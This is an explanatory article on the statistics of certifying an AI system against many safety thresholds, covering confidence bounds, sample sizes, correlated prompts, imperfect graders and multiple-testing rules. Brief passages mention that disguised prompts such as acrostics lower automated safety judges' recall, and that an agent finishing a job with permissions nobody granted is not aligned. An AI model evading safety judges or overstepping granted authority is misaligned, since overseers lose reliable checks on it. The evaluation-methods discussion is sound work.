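# Statistical errors when an AI system must pass many safety thresholds at once

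## What does it mean to certify an AI system against many thresholds?

Certifying an AI system means declaring, based on tests, that it is safe enough to use. Developers, regulators and outside laboratories do this, usually before a release and for many hazards at once, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon or leaking personal data. One way to decide is to set a numerical limit for each hazard and certify the system only if tests show that it stays under every limit. The statistics behind such decisions are older than AI. Factories use them to accept or refuse batches of goods, and drug regulators use them for medicines that must relieve several symptoms.

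Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the main European, Chinese and American AI rules and found none that states in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable rate of bad outcomes and the conditions of use, and that testers only then measure the system against that rate. The first step is a value judgement, which engineers cannot derive from test data. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, by which a society accepts a certain number of accidents in exchange for mobility. Aviation set its acceptable rate long ago, allowing a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours.

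### Criteria, violations and thresholds

A *criterion* is one safety requirement, such as never giving weapon instructions. A *violation* is an output or action that breaks a criterion. The *violation rate* is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution, violates a given criterion. The *threshold* is the highest violation rate the criterion allows.

AILuminate, a public benchmark for chatbot safety, uses such thresholds. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, feeds prompts to a system and uses other AI models to judge which responses are violations. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, each system receives a grade for every hazard and one overall. The top grade on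 MLCommons' published scale requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses.

A threshold above zero permits some violations. A system that violates a criterion once in 1,000 uses meets a threshold of one in 1,000, but if it receives a million relevant requests a day, it produces about 1,000 violations a day.

Testers also need to define "one use" before they count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 total. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user encounters. Kaur adds that a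 harm rate always depends on how testers try to provoke harm and what they agree to count as harm, as well as on the model.

### Pass-all and compensatory rules

With several criteria, the evaluator needs a rule for turning the results into one verdict. Under a *pass-all rule* (or conjunctive rule), the evaluator certifies the system only if it passes the test for every criterion. Under a *compensatory rule*, the evaluator combines the scores, so a good result on one criterion can offset a bad one on another.

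Drug trials sometimes require success on every outcome and sometimes merge outcomes into one score. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes an approach to migraine drugs in which a drug counts as effective only if it increases both the share of patients free of pain two hours after the dose and the share free of whichever other symptom, such as nausea, troubles them most. A large gain on pain cannot make up for no gain on the other symptom. Schizophrenia trials, by contrast, often rate each patient on a scale that merges scores from several domains into one number. Merging is a problem for safety because an average can rise while one component gets worse.

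Someone who calls a system "fully aligned" is claiming that it satisfies every criterion at once. This is a pass-all claim, so it is false if the system violates even one criterion, however good its results on the others.

The same logic applies to a single action. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) defines an aligned action as one that carries out the user's intent, stays within the authority the user granted and is not controlled by instructions an attacker planted. If an AI agent finishes the job by using permissions nobody gave it, its action meets the first condition but not the second, so it is not aligned, even though it would pass a check of whether the job got done.

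### Two ways for the verdict to be wrong

The evaluator can make two errors: passing a system that exceeds at least one threshold, or failing a system that meets them all.

| | The system meets every threshold | The system exceeds at least one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: pass** | Correct | False pass: users and the public bear the cost |
| **Verdict: fail** | False fail: the developer and would-be users bear the cost | Correct |

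A *false pass* is the certification of a system that exceeds at least one threshold. A *false fail* is the refusal of a system that meets every threshold. The distinction comes from industrial quality control, where *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the systems-engineering reference work SEBoK, calls the two errors "consumer risk" and "producer risk". Those names fit AI a little awkwardly because both errors can harm other people too. After a false pass, someone who uses weapon instructions from a chatbot may injure people who have never used it. A false fail loses the developer sales and time, but *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also keeps a safe and useful model from people who would have benefited.

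The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. Kaur expresses this as the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. A regulator who sets this ratio at 100, and who thinks before testing that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, should demand evidence strong enough to shift those odds toward safety by a factor of 100.

### What α, β and a confidence bound mean

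False passes and false fails are errors in the verdict on the whole system. That verdict depends on a separate test for each criterion, and each test has its own error probabilities. *α* (alpha) is the highest allowed probability that a test passes a criterion whose threshold the system exceeds. *β* (beta) is the probability that a test fails a criterion whose threshold the system meets, and 1 − β is the test's *power*.

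The evaluator chooses α before seeing any data. By convention, α is often 5%, though the FDA notes that drug trials usually allow only 2.5% for a false finding of benefit. β is harder to state as one number because it depends on how safe the system is. A system just under the threshold is difficult to tell from one just over it, so it will often fail, while a system that almost never violates the criterion will usually pass.

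Factory inspection uses the two letters the other way round. In NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, α is the risk of rejecting a good batch and β is the risk of accepting a bad one. The meanings are reversed because inspectors start by assuming the batch is good, while safety certification starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

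An α of 5% limits the chance that an unsafe system passes the test to 5%. The share of certified systems that are unsafe can be much higher, because it also depends on the test's power and on which systems developers submit. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems for a test on one criterion, and 900 of them barely exceed the threshold. At an α of 5%, about 45 of those 900 pass. If the test has a power of 50% for the 100 safe systems, about 50 of them pass too. Nearly half of the 95 certified systems are then unsafe, even though the test worked as designed.

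An *upper confidence bound* is easy to misread in the same way. It is a limit computed from test data by a method whose result falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, usually 5%. Kaur works out that a *clean result* (a test run with no observed violations) on 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs, or about one in 174. A system with a true rate above 0.57% would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this system's rate is below 0.57%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list that reading among 25 common errors. The true rate is a fixed number, and the bound either lies above it or does not. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before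 the test.

Training does not reliably prevent this error. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found such misreadings in every group. Some readers of a safety report will therefore probably misinterpret "95% confidence".

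The bound and the test give the same decision. A criterion passes if the upper bound is no higher than the threshold and fails otherwise, even if the evaluator saw no violations.

### Who has to prove what

To certify an AI system, an evaluator starts by assuming that its violation rate is at or above the threshold. Feng and colleagues treat this assumption as the null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test rejects only when the evidence against it is strong. The evaluator certifies the system only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

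An evaluator could instead presume that a system is safe and withhold the certificate only on clear evidence of harm. Weak testing would then favour the developer, and an evaluator who ran no tests would have no grounds to refuse. Suppose a system violates a criterion five times in 1,000 uses, and the threshold is one in 1,000. A test of 100 uses will find no violations about 61% of the time. An evaluator who looks only for evidence of harm would pass the system in all those cases, while one who demands evidence of safety would refuse, because a system over the limit can often go 100 uses without a violation.

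Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared two rules for approving model updates in a simulation. They tested an updated model on 512 examples, with its loss of quality set slightly above the allowed limit. A rule that blocked the update only when it detected harm let the update through in 92.7% of trials. A rule that required proof that the loss was acceptable, with α at 5%, let it through in 2.9%.

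The strict presumption that a system is unsafe causes some safe systems to fail. As the FDA says of drug trials, keeping the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, because the sample may have been too small. A fail verdict may therefore mean that the system is unsafe, or only that nobody has tested it enough.

There is also a safety-specific reason to put the burden on this side. A researcher can prove that a system can do something with one good demonstration. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with alignment research, where researchers must show that the system will not do something, even when hostile users push it or when it meets conditions the tests did not include.

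### Independent uses from a stated distribution

All these probabilities hold only if the evaluator draws uses at random from a distribution stated in advance, and the draws are independent, so that one draw does not change the chance of a violation in another.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. Test writers often produce hundreds of prompts from a few templates, and a system that handles one prompt from a template well will tend to handle the others well too, so the number of prompts overstates the evidence. Kaur counts 100 prompts from an expert attacker, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial. A second trial would have to start from scratch, with another attacker or at least no memory of the previous attempt.

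The distribution matters just as much, because a bound holds only for the distribution the sample came from. If a hazard appears only in requests in one language, which half the users speak but the testers hardly ever sampled, the test can find no violations while the violation rate in deployment is high. Increasing the sample size will not reveal this if the mix of languages stays the same. Applying a bound from the test to real use requires a separate argument that the two distributions are alike in the ways that matter. Greenland and colleagues remark that assumptions of random sampling are easy to write down but hard to satisfy or check, and this seems to be true of AI testing as well.

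### A running example with 20 criteria

In the example used for the calculations, an evaluator tests one fixed version of an AI system on 20 criteria. Each criterion has a threshold of one violation in 1,000 uses, the same level as AILuminate's top grade. The evaluator tests each criterion on its own independent sample of 2,995 uses, drawn from a distribution suited to that criterion, for a total of 59,900 uses. The *acceptance number*, the most violations the evaluator can observe on a criterion and still pass it, is zero. The rule is pass-all, so a single violation in any sample fails the system.

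Kaur's figure of 2,995 is based on an α of 5% for each criterion. It comes from an exact calculation that is approximated by the "rule of three", a shortcut for bounding the rate of an event that never occurred in testing.

The example also assumes that the evaluator catches every violation and never flags a harmless output. Real judges, human or machine, make both kinds of error. If an AI judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, about eleven of every twelve flags would be mistaken for a system exactly at the threshold. Feng and colleagues correct for such errors by first measuring the judge against a smaller set of human labels.

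Three questions about this set-up are easy to run together:

- How do the chances of a false pass and a false fail change as the number of criteria grows? This is a matter of how 20 separate tests combine into one verdict.
- How many uses must an evaluator sample to bound one rare violation rate? This arises with a single criterion and depends on how low the threshold is.
- Can testing show that no criterion is violated at all? Here the threshold is zero instead of one in 1,000, and it is not obvious that any finite sample would be large enough.

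## How many clean results does it take to bound a rare violation rate?

An evaluator who sees no violations of one criterion still needs to know how high the violation rate could be. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 3/n after n clean uses.

### Deriving the rule of three

Let p be the true violation rate. One use is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent uses are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time, because any higher rate would make it rarer than that. To find the bound:

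1. Set the probability of a clean result to 5%: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 2.996.
4. Divide by n and round up: p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is conservative, since 3/n is always slightly above the exact bound. It works even for small samples. With 20 clean results, 3/n gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

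James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule of three widely known in their 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, date its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describe its origin as unknown.

The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. In general the constant is −ln(α), which is 2.30 for 90% confidence, 4.61 for 99% and 5.30 for 99.5%. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A rate cannot be below zero, so after a clean result only the upper end can be wrong. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that such an interval therefore has 97.5% confidence, which makes its constant 3.69. In the running example, an evaluator who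 used this interval by mistake would get an upper bound of 0.123% from 2,995 clean uses and would fail the system on a threshold of 0.1%.

### Sample sizes for different thresholds

To plan a test, the evaluator solves the same equation for n. The number of clean results needed is ln(α) / ln(1 − threshold), rounded up. The 95% column below matches Kaur's figures.

| Threshold | Clean results needed at 95% | Clean results needed at 99% |
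|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more clean uses, while making the threshold ten times lower takes ten times as many. With 20 criteria, each with a threshold of one in 100,000, the evaluator would need almost six million clean uses. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts.

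A sensible threshold depends on how many people will use the system, although the sample size needed to test a given threshold does not. If a chatbot receives a million relevant requests a day and the regulator will tolerate ten violations a day, the threshold has to be one violation in 100,000 requests.

These figures assume plain random sampling. Some other test methods need fewer samples, at the price of further assumptions.

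### A clean result does not mean a rate of zero

Surgeons made this mistake in the early years of keyhole surgery, when some reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across these series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend the technique based on a single series.

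In the running example, a system that violates a criterion once in 5,000 uses has a 55% chance of producing 2,995 clean results in a row. The system meets the threshold of one in 1,000, so it should pass, but claiming that it never violates the criterion would be false.

The textbook formula for a proportion's margin of error, 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), contributes to this mistake. When the observed rate r is zero, the margin is also zero, however small the sample. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a warning from emergency medicine that such approximations can break down when events are rare or unobserved. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that avoids this problem when it estimates how many documents in a collection match a query by checking a sample. If no sampled document matches, the service reports an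 upper limit based on the 90% constant, 2.303/n, so the user sees "fewer than" some number instead of zero.

The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. Suppose one laboratory reports 300 clean uses of its model and another reports 3,000. The bounds are 1% and 0.1%, but they differ only because the second laboratory tested more, and the two models could have the same violation rate. Getting a single best guess above zero from a clean result requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand, as in Laplace's rule of succession.

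### What if the evaluator observes violations?

The same reasoning works with violations in the sample. If the evaluator observes k violations in n uses, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n uses contain violations. With k = 0, only (1 − p)^n remains, which leads to the rule of three. Statisticians call the resulting bound the *Clopper-Pearson bound*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies such bounds to AI agents and credits them to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. For k above zero the equation has no simple solution, but software can quickly compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

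When violations are rare, the bound is close to a constant divided by n.

| Violations observed | 95% upper bound | Bound with n = 2,995 | Uses needed for a threshold of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.100% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.158% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.210% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 0.259% | about 7,750 |
| 4 | 9.15/n | 0.306% | about 9,150 |

A system with one violation in 2,995 uses fails because the upper bound on its violation rate is above 0.1%, even though its observed rate of 0.033% is a third of that threshold. The evaluator cannot then extend the same test to 4,742 uses and pass the system if no further violation appears. That would give a system exactly at the threshold a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The evaluator has to choose the sample size and the acceptance number before the test.

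Anthropic found that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response from Claude 2. The observed rate is 1.2%, but the one-sided upper bound is about 2.8%, more than twice as high. Kaur reports a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, whose upper end is higher because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

Other valid bounds exist, but they can be much looser for rare events. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compared three bounds on simulated samples of 200 with a true error rate of 10%. The Clopper-Pearson bound averaged 14.3%, while the Hoeffding bound, a popular general-purpose formula, averaged 18.7%. The gap widens as rates fall. With no violations, the Hoeffding bound is √(3/(2n)), so 2,995 clean uses would give a bound of 2.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean uses, 500 times as many as the Clopper-Pearson bound requires.

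### Related prompts count for less

All of this assumes that the uses are independent. If an evaluator writes 120 templates and makes 25 variants of each, the 3,000 prompts contain less information than 3,000 unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike results are within a group. It is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all prompts in a group always give the same result. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.34% instead of 0.1%.

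Kaur warns that this last step is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes how much the variance of an average grows, not the probability of seeing no violations. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own violation rate drawn from a beta distribution. For 120 clean templates of 25 variants with ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.20%. This is lower than 0.34% but still twice what the evaluator would report by ignoring the templates. To reach 0.1% under the same model, the evaluator would need 243 templates, or 6,075 prompts.

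Adding more variants of the same templates soon helps very little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, however large m is. With ρ = 0.1, each template counts as at most ten independent prompts.

Researchers have measured ρ on several AI benchmarks, and the values differ greatly. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied programming tasks from software repositories and school mathematics problems generated from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests maintenance advice with many question variants per rule, and *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts to see which people AI models mention.

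| Source | What the items share | ρ | Items per group | Design effect | 100 items are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu | A mathematics template | 0.74 | 10 | 7.7 | 13 |
| Qiu | A software repository | 0.037 | 20 | 1.7 | 59 |
| *Who Gets Named* | A prompt | 0.258 | 20 | 5.9 | 17 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | A maintenance rule | 0.90 | about 45 | about 40 | 2 or 3 |

Ignoring correlation between results can make a confidence interval much less reliable than its stated level. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems as ten variants of each of ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

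None of these studies measured rare safety violations, so their values of ρ may not apply to such violations. The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a clean result either, because every prompt gave the same outcome. The estimate has to come from other data, and Qiu found that this can work on the programming benchmark. Results from ten earlier systems predicted, usually within 3%, how much the typical spread of scores for 119 other systems would grow when the tasks came from fewer repositories. For safety tests, an evaluator could similarly use an older model that does commit violations, though a newer model might fail on different kinds of prompt. Writing more templates with fewer variants of each is safer.

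### Violations the grader misses

A "clean" use in a test report is one that the grader, a person or an AI model, did not flag. If the grader misses violations, the true rate can be higher than the bound.

Let *recall* be the share of true violations that the grader catches. Feng and colleagues express the rate of flagged outputs as

flagged rate = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × true violation rate.

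If the grader raises no false alarms, the rate of flagged uses is its recall times the true violation rate, p. A run of n uses without a flag therefore bounds recall × p at 3/n, and so bounds p at 3/(n × recall). A grader that misses half of all violations doubles the bound to 6/n. In the running example, 2,995 uses without a flag would then bound the violation rate only at 0.2%, and the evaluator would need 5,990 to bound it at 0.1%.

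Some graders do miss that many. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared AI graders with human labels on 1,250 responses in four harm categories. GPT-5 caught 47.9% of the harmful cases, which would multiply the bound by 2.1, and DeepSeek V3.1 caught 32.2%, which would multiply it by 3.1. Both graders were more than 93% accurate, but accuracy is almost no use here because only about 3% of the labels were harmful. A grader that never flagged anything would have been right about 97% of the time.

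Other graders catch a larger share of violations. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini caught 99 of 112 responses that people had labelled unsafe, which would raise the bound by only 13%. Recall can also vary by criterion. The grader in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) caught 98% of confidentiality violations but 86% of authorization violations. An evaluator with 20 criteria may therefore need a separate recall figure and sample size for each.

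An attack that fools the system may also fool the grader. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated safety judges against various ways of disguising Chinese prompts. Acrostics, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines, reduced the recall of all seven. Recall measured on plain requests would therefore overstate a judge's recall on a test full of such attacks.

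Adding graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to miss the same things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges on a language-inference task gave about as much information as two independent judges. Repeated ratings from the same model add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten of them carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

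False alarms are easier to deal with than missed violations, since a person can review every flagged output and dismiss the mistakes. Nobody reviews the outputs the grader passed unless the evaluator has people check a sample. If violations are rare, that sample will contain hardly any, and a good estimate of recall needs many. The evaluator then has to take violations from less safe systems or write them by hand, and those may be easier for the grader to detect than the subtle ones a safer system would produce.

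The recall estimate also has a margin of error. If the evaluator combines a 95% lower bound on recall with a 95% upper bound on the flagged rate, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 10%. Keeping that chance to 5% means splitting it between the two bounds, for example 2.5% each, which makes both looser.

### Repeating one prompt or sampling many

An AI model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a violation the next. An evaluator who can run a model 3,000 times could send one prompt 3,000 times, which estimates the violation rate for that prompt, or send 3,000 different prompts once each, which estimates the average rate across prompts of that kind.

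Repeating one prompt measures how often that prompt draws a violation. Sampling many prompts measures the average over the whole distribution of prompts, which is the violation rate that the threshold limits. If a system always commits a violation on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, its violation rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who picks one prompt and runs it 3,000 times will almost certainly see only clean results, and even a million runs would reveal nothing about the prompts that draw violations. In terms of the design effect, the test is one group with a ρ of 1, so all the runs together count as a single use.

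Sending the same prompt repeatedly is the right way to measure how often that prompt leads to a violation. If it does so 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one violation. A test that samples only one answer per prompt would usually miss this risk.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared shallow and deep sampling on the same 90 prompts. With three answers per prompt, the open-weight models Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, 19.5% and 7.8% of their answers were unacceptable. Unacceptable answers included incoherent text and responses that did not clearly refuse a harmful request.

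Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide risk, but sampling depth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Three answers and 100 answers to the same prompts have the same expected average, and more answers only make the estimate more precise. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gave half credit for an answer that neither helped nor clearly refused. Even so, the answers from the deeper test would have given Gemma a score of only about 0.88. Deeper sampling does reliably reveal which prompts draw occasional violations, because a prompt that produces no violations in three answers may produce some in 100.

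When certifying that the average violation rate meets a threshold, testing new prompts is generally more useful than collecting repeated answers to the same ones. Collecting 100 answers to each of 90 prompts shows how the system behaves on those prompts, but the evidence about other prompts users might send still comes from a sample of 90.

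## Does an unsafe system become more likely to pass as criteria are added?

An unsafe system does not become more likely to pass as criteria are added, as long as the evaluator requires evidence of safety on every criterion and gives a single verdict. The probability of a false pass is then at most α, however many criteria there are. Errors do accumulate if the evaluator treats the result for each criterion as a separate claim. If the evaluator tests for evidence of harm instead of evidence of safety, the standard correction for multiple tests makes an unsafe system more likely to pass.

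### The intersection-union test

In the running example, the evaluator tests each of 20 criteria at an α of 5% and certifies the system only if it passes all 20. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The hypothesis that the system is unsafe is a union because it is true if the system exceeds any of the 20 thresholds. The results that lead to a certificate form an intersection because the system must pass every criterion.

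In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) proved that this procedure keeps the risk of accepting a bad product at α. His example was upholstery fabric, for which an American industry standard set limits on strength, colourfastness, flammability and other properties. A realistic model of how these properties vary together would be very hard to build, but a buyer can easily test each one separately. Berger was surprised not to find such a simple method in the literature on quality control.

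The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the system is unsafe. Then it exceeds the threshold of at least one criterion. Pick one such criterion and call it j.
2. The evaluator certifies the system only if every criterion passes, so the system cannot get a certificate unless criterion j passes.
3. The probability of a certificate is therefore no higher than the probability that criterion j passes.
4. Criterion j is over its threshold, so its test passes it with probability at most α.

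In symbols, P(certificate) ≤ P(criterion j passes) ≤ α.

This argument does not depend on the number of criteria. It also does not require the tests to be independent of each other, because no step multiplies probabilities. An evaluator can therefore score the same conversations on several criteria, even though one strange conversation can then affect several results. The uses within each criterion's sample still have to be independent.

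Zhang and colleagues give the same proof for model updates, using p-values. Here a p-value is the probability that a system exactly at the threshold would produce a result at least as good as the observed one. For 2,995 uses without a failure and a threshold of one failure in 1,000 uses, it is just under 5%. The evaluator certifies the system only if the largest p-value across all criteria is at most α.

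Adding criteria cannot make a given system more likely to pass if the existing tests stay the same, because the system must still pass all of them as well as the new ones. But it can turn a correct pass into a false one. Suppose a system leaks personal data too often but meets all 19 thresholds on a list that omits privacy. Certifying it is correct by the evaluator's standard. Once the evaluator adds privacy as a twentieth criterion, certifying the system would be a false pass, though the system will now rarely pass.

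The guarantee also depends on keeping α the same for every test. Suppose the evaluator doubles the list to 40 criteria but keeps the budget at 59,900 uses, or about 1,497 per criterion. A clean result on 1,497 uses gives an upper bound of 0.2%, so no criterion can pass a threshold of 0.1%. If the evaluator ignores the bound and passes every criterion with a clean result, a criterion at its threshold will pass 22% of the time. Adding criteria would then make false passes more likely, but only because the evaluator weakened each test.

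### The worst case is a single bad criterion

Berger also showed that the risk of a false pass can reach the limit of α. For one-sided standards such as a maximum violation rate, this happens when the product just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the running example, a system that barely exceeds one threshold and never violates the other 19 criteria has a 5% chance of being certified.

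Any further weakness lowers an unsafe system's chance of passing. A system barely over two thresholds passes only if two independent tests both err, which happens about once in 400 attempts. With five thresholds barely exceeded, the chance is about one in 3.2 million. Exceeding a single threshold by more has a similar effect. A system with a violation rate of 0.2%, twice the threshold, also has about a one in 400 chance of completing 2,995 uses without a violation.

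Criteria that an unsafe system meets can also lower its chance of passing. Suppose the system barely exceeds one threshold and violates each of the other 19 criteria once in 5,000 uses, which is well within the limit. Its chance of getting a certificate is about one in 1.8 million, because it passes each of those 19 criteria only 55% of the time. This extra protection comes from using a test that nearly every safe system with similar rates would also fail.

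Failing several criteria instead of one gives less extra protection against wrongful approval when the tests are correlated. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) simulated small drug trials with two outcomes, in which a treatment counts as effective only if it improves both. When the treatment improved neither, the joint test wrongly approved it in 0.1% of runs if the outcomes were almost uncorrelated, 1.9% at a correlation of 0.7 and 3.1% at 0.9. When it clearly improved one outcome and did nothing for the other, which is close to Berger's worst case, the error rate was between 4.1% and 4.6% at all three correlations.

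An FDA summary sheet states that requiring success on every outcome makes a false finding of benefit less likely than testing any single outcome does. This is usually true, but an evaluator should not promise a false-pass rate below α, because a system with one serious weakness and an otherwise excellent record is quite plausible, particularly if its developer has trained it against the other 19 hazards.

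### Why 20 tests do not leave 36% confidence

Passing 20 tests at 95% confidence each does not reduce the confidence that the system meets every threshold to 36%. A common objection gets that figure by raising 0.95 to the 20th power. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the probability of a different event.

Suppose the system is barely over all 20 thresholds. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly failing the system on its criterion, and the chance that all 20 do so is 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the system passes at least one criterion by mistake. But the evaluator certifies the system only if all 20 tests err, which has a probability of about one in 10^26.

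Now suppose the system is over only one threshold. It meets the other 19, so a false pass can only come from an error on the remaining test, and that error happens at most 5% of the time.

If each of 20 independent confidence bounds has exactly a 95% chance of lying above the true rate, all 20 do so only 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that their proof covers the joint decision and does not guarantee that every bound is right at once. An evaluator who wants to rely on the values of all 20 bounds therefore needs wider ones.

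Neither 36% nor 95% is the probability that a certified system is safe.

### Errors accumulate when each criterion is a separate claim

Suppose the evaluator publishes a scorecard instead of a single verdict, with a tick for each criterion the system passes. A hospital might buy the system because of its tick for privacy, and a school because of its tick for violent content. Each tick is a claim that someone may act on, even if the system failed other criteria.

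The chance that at least one of these claims is false is the *familywise error rate*. If the system is barely over all K thresholds and the tests are independent, this rate is 1 − (1 − α)^K. The table compares the rate with the chance that the same system passes all K tests.

| Criteria, all barely over their thresholds | At least one false tick | False pass under the pass-all rule |
|---|---|---|
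| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.0125% |
| 10 | 40% | effectively zero |
| 20 | 64% | effectively zero |
| 100 | 99% | effectively zero |

The 2017 draft of the FDA's guidance uses the same formula to show the risk in trials where success on any one outcome is enough to call a drug effective. With ten independent outcomes, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of a false success. According to the draft, this problem doesn't arise if a drug has to succeed on every outcome, because there is "only one way to succeed".

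The familywise error rate depends on how many thresholds the system really exceeds, which the evaluator does not know. If it exceeds two of 20, only two ticks can be false, and the chance of at least one false tick is 9.75% when the tests are independent. Correlation between tests also changes the rate. If the system exceeded all 20 thresholds and the tests always gave the same result, the chance of any false tick would be 5%, but whenever one tick was false, all 20 would be. The average number of false ticks would be one, the same as with 20 independent tests.

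### When a Bonferroni correction is needed

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 criteria, the evaluator tests each one at 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so here it is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. Like the proof for the pass-all rule, this holds whether or not the tests are independent.

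The correction roughly doubles the testing required in the running example, from 2,995 clean uses per criterion to 5,989. With 100 criteria, each would need 7,598.

The need for the correction depends on how partial results are used. If a developer may switch on each feature of the system as soon as the matching criterion passes, one false pass out of 20 is enough to release something unsafe, so the evaluator should apply the correction. If the evaluator publishes the individual passes only when all 20 criteria pass, no correction is necessary. Any published pass can then be false only if the overall verdict is also a false pass, and the chance of that is already at most 5%.

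Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe a rule that contains both situations. Teams at Spotify test a change to the app by giving it to only some users. They release the change only if it improves at least one "success" metric and does not harm any "guardrail" metric by more than a set margin. For example, a team might want people to play more music without losing too much podcast listening.

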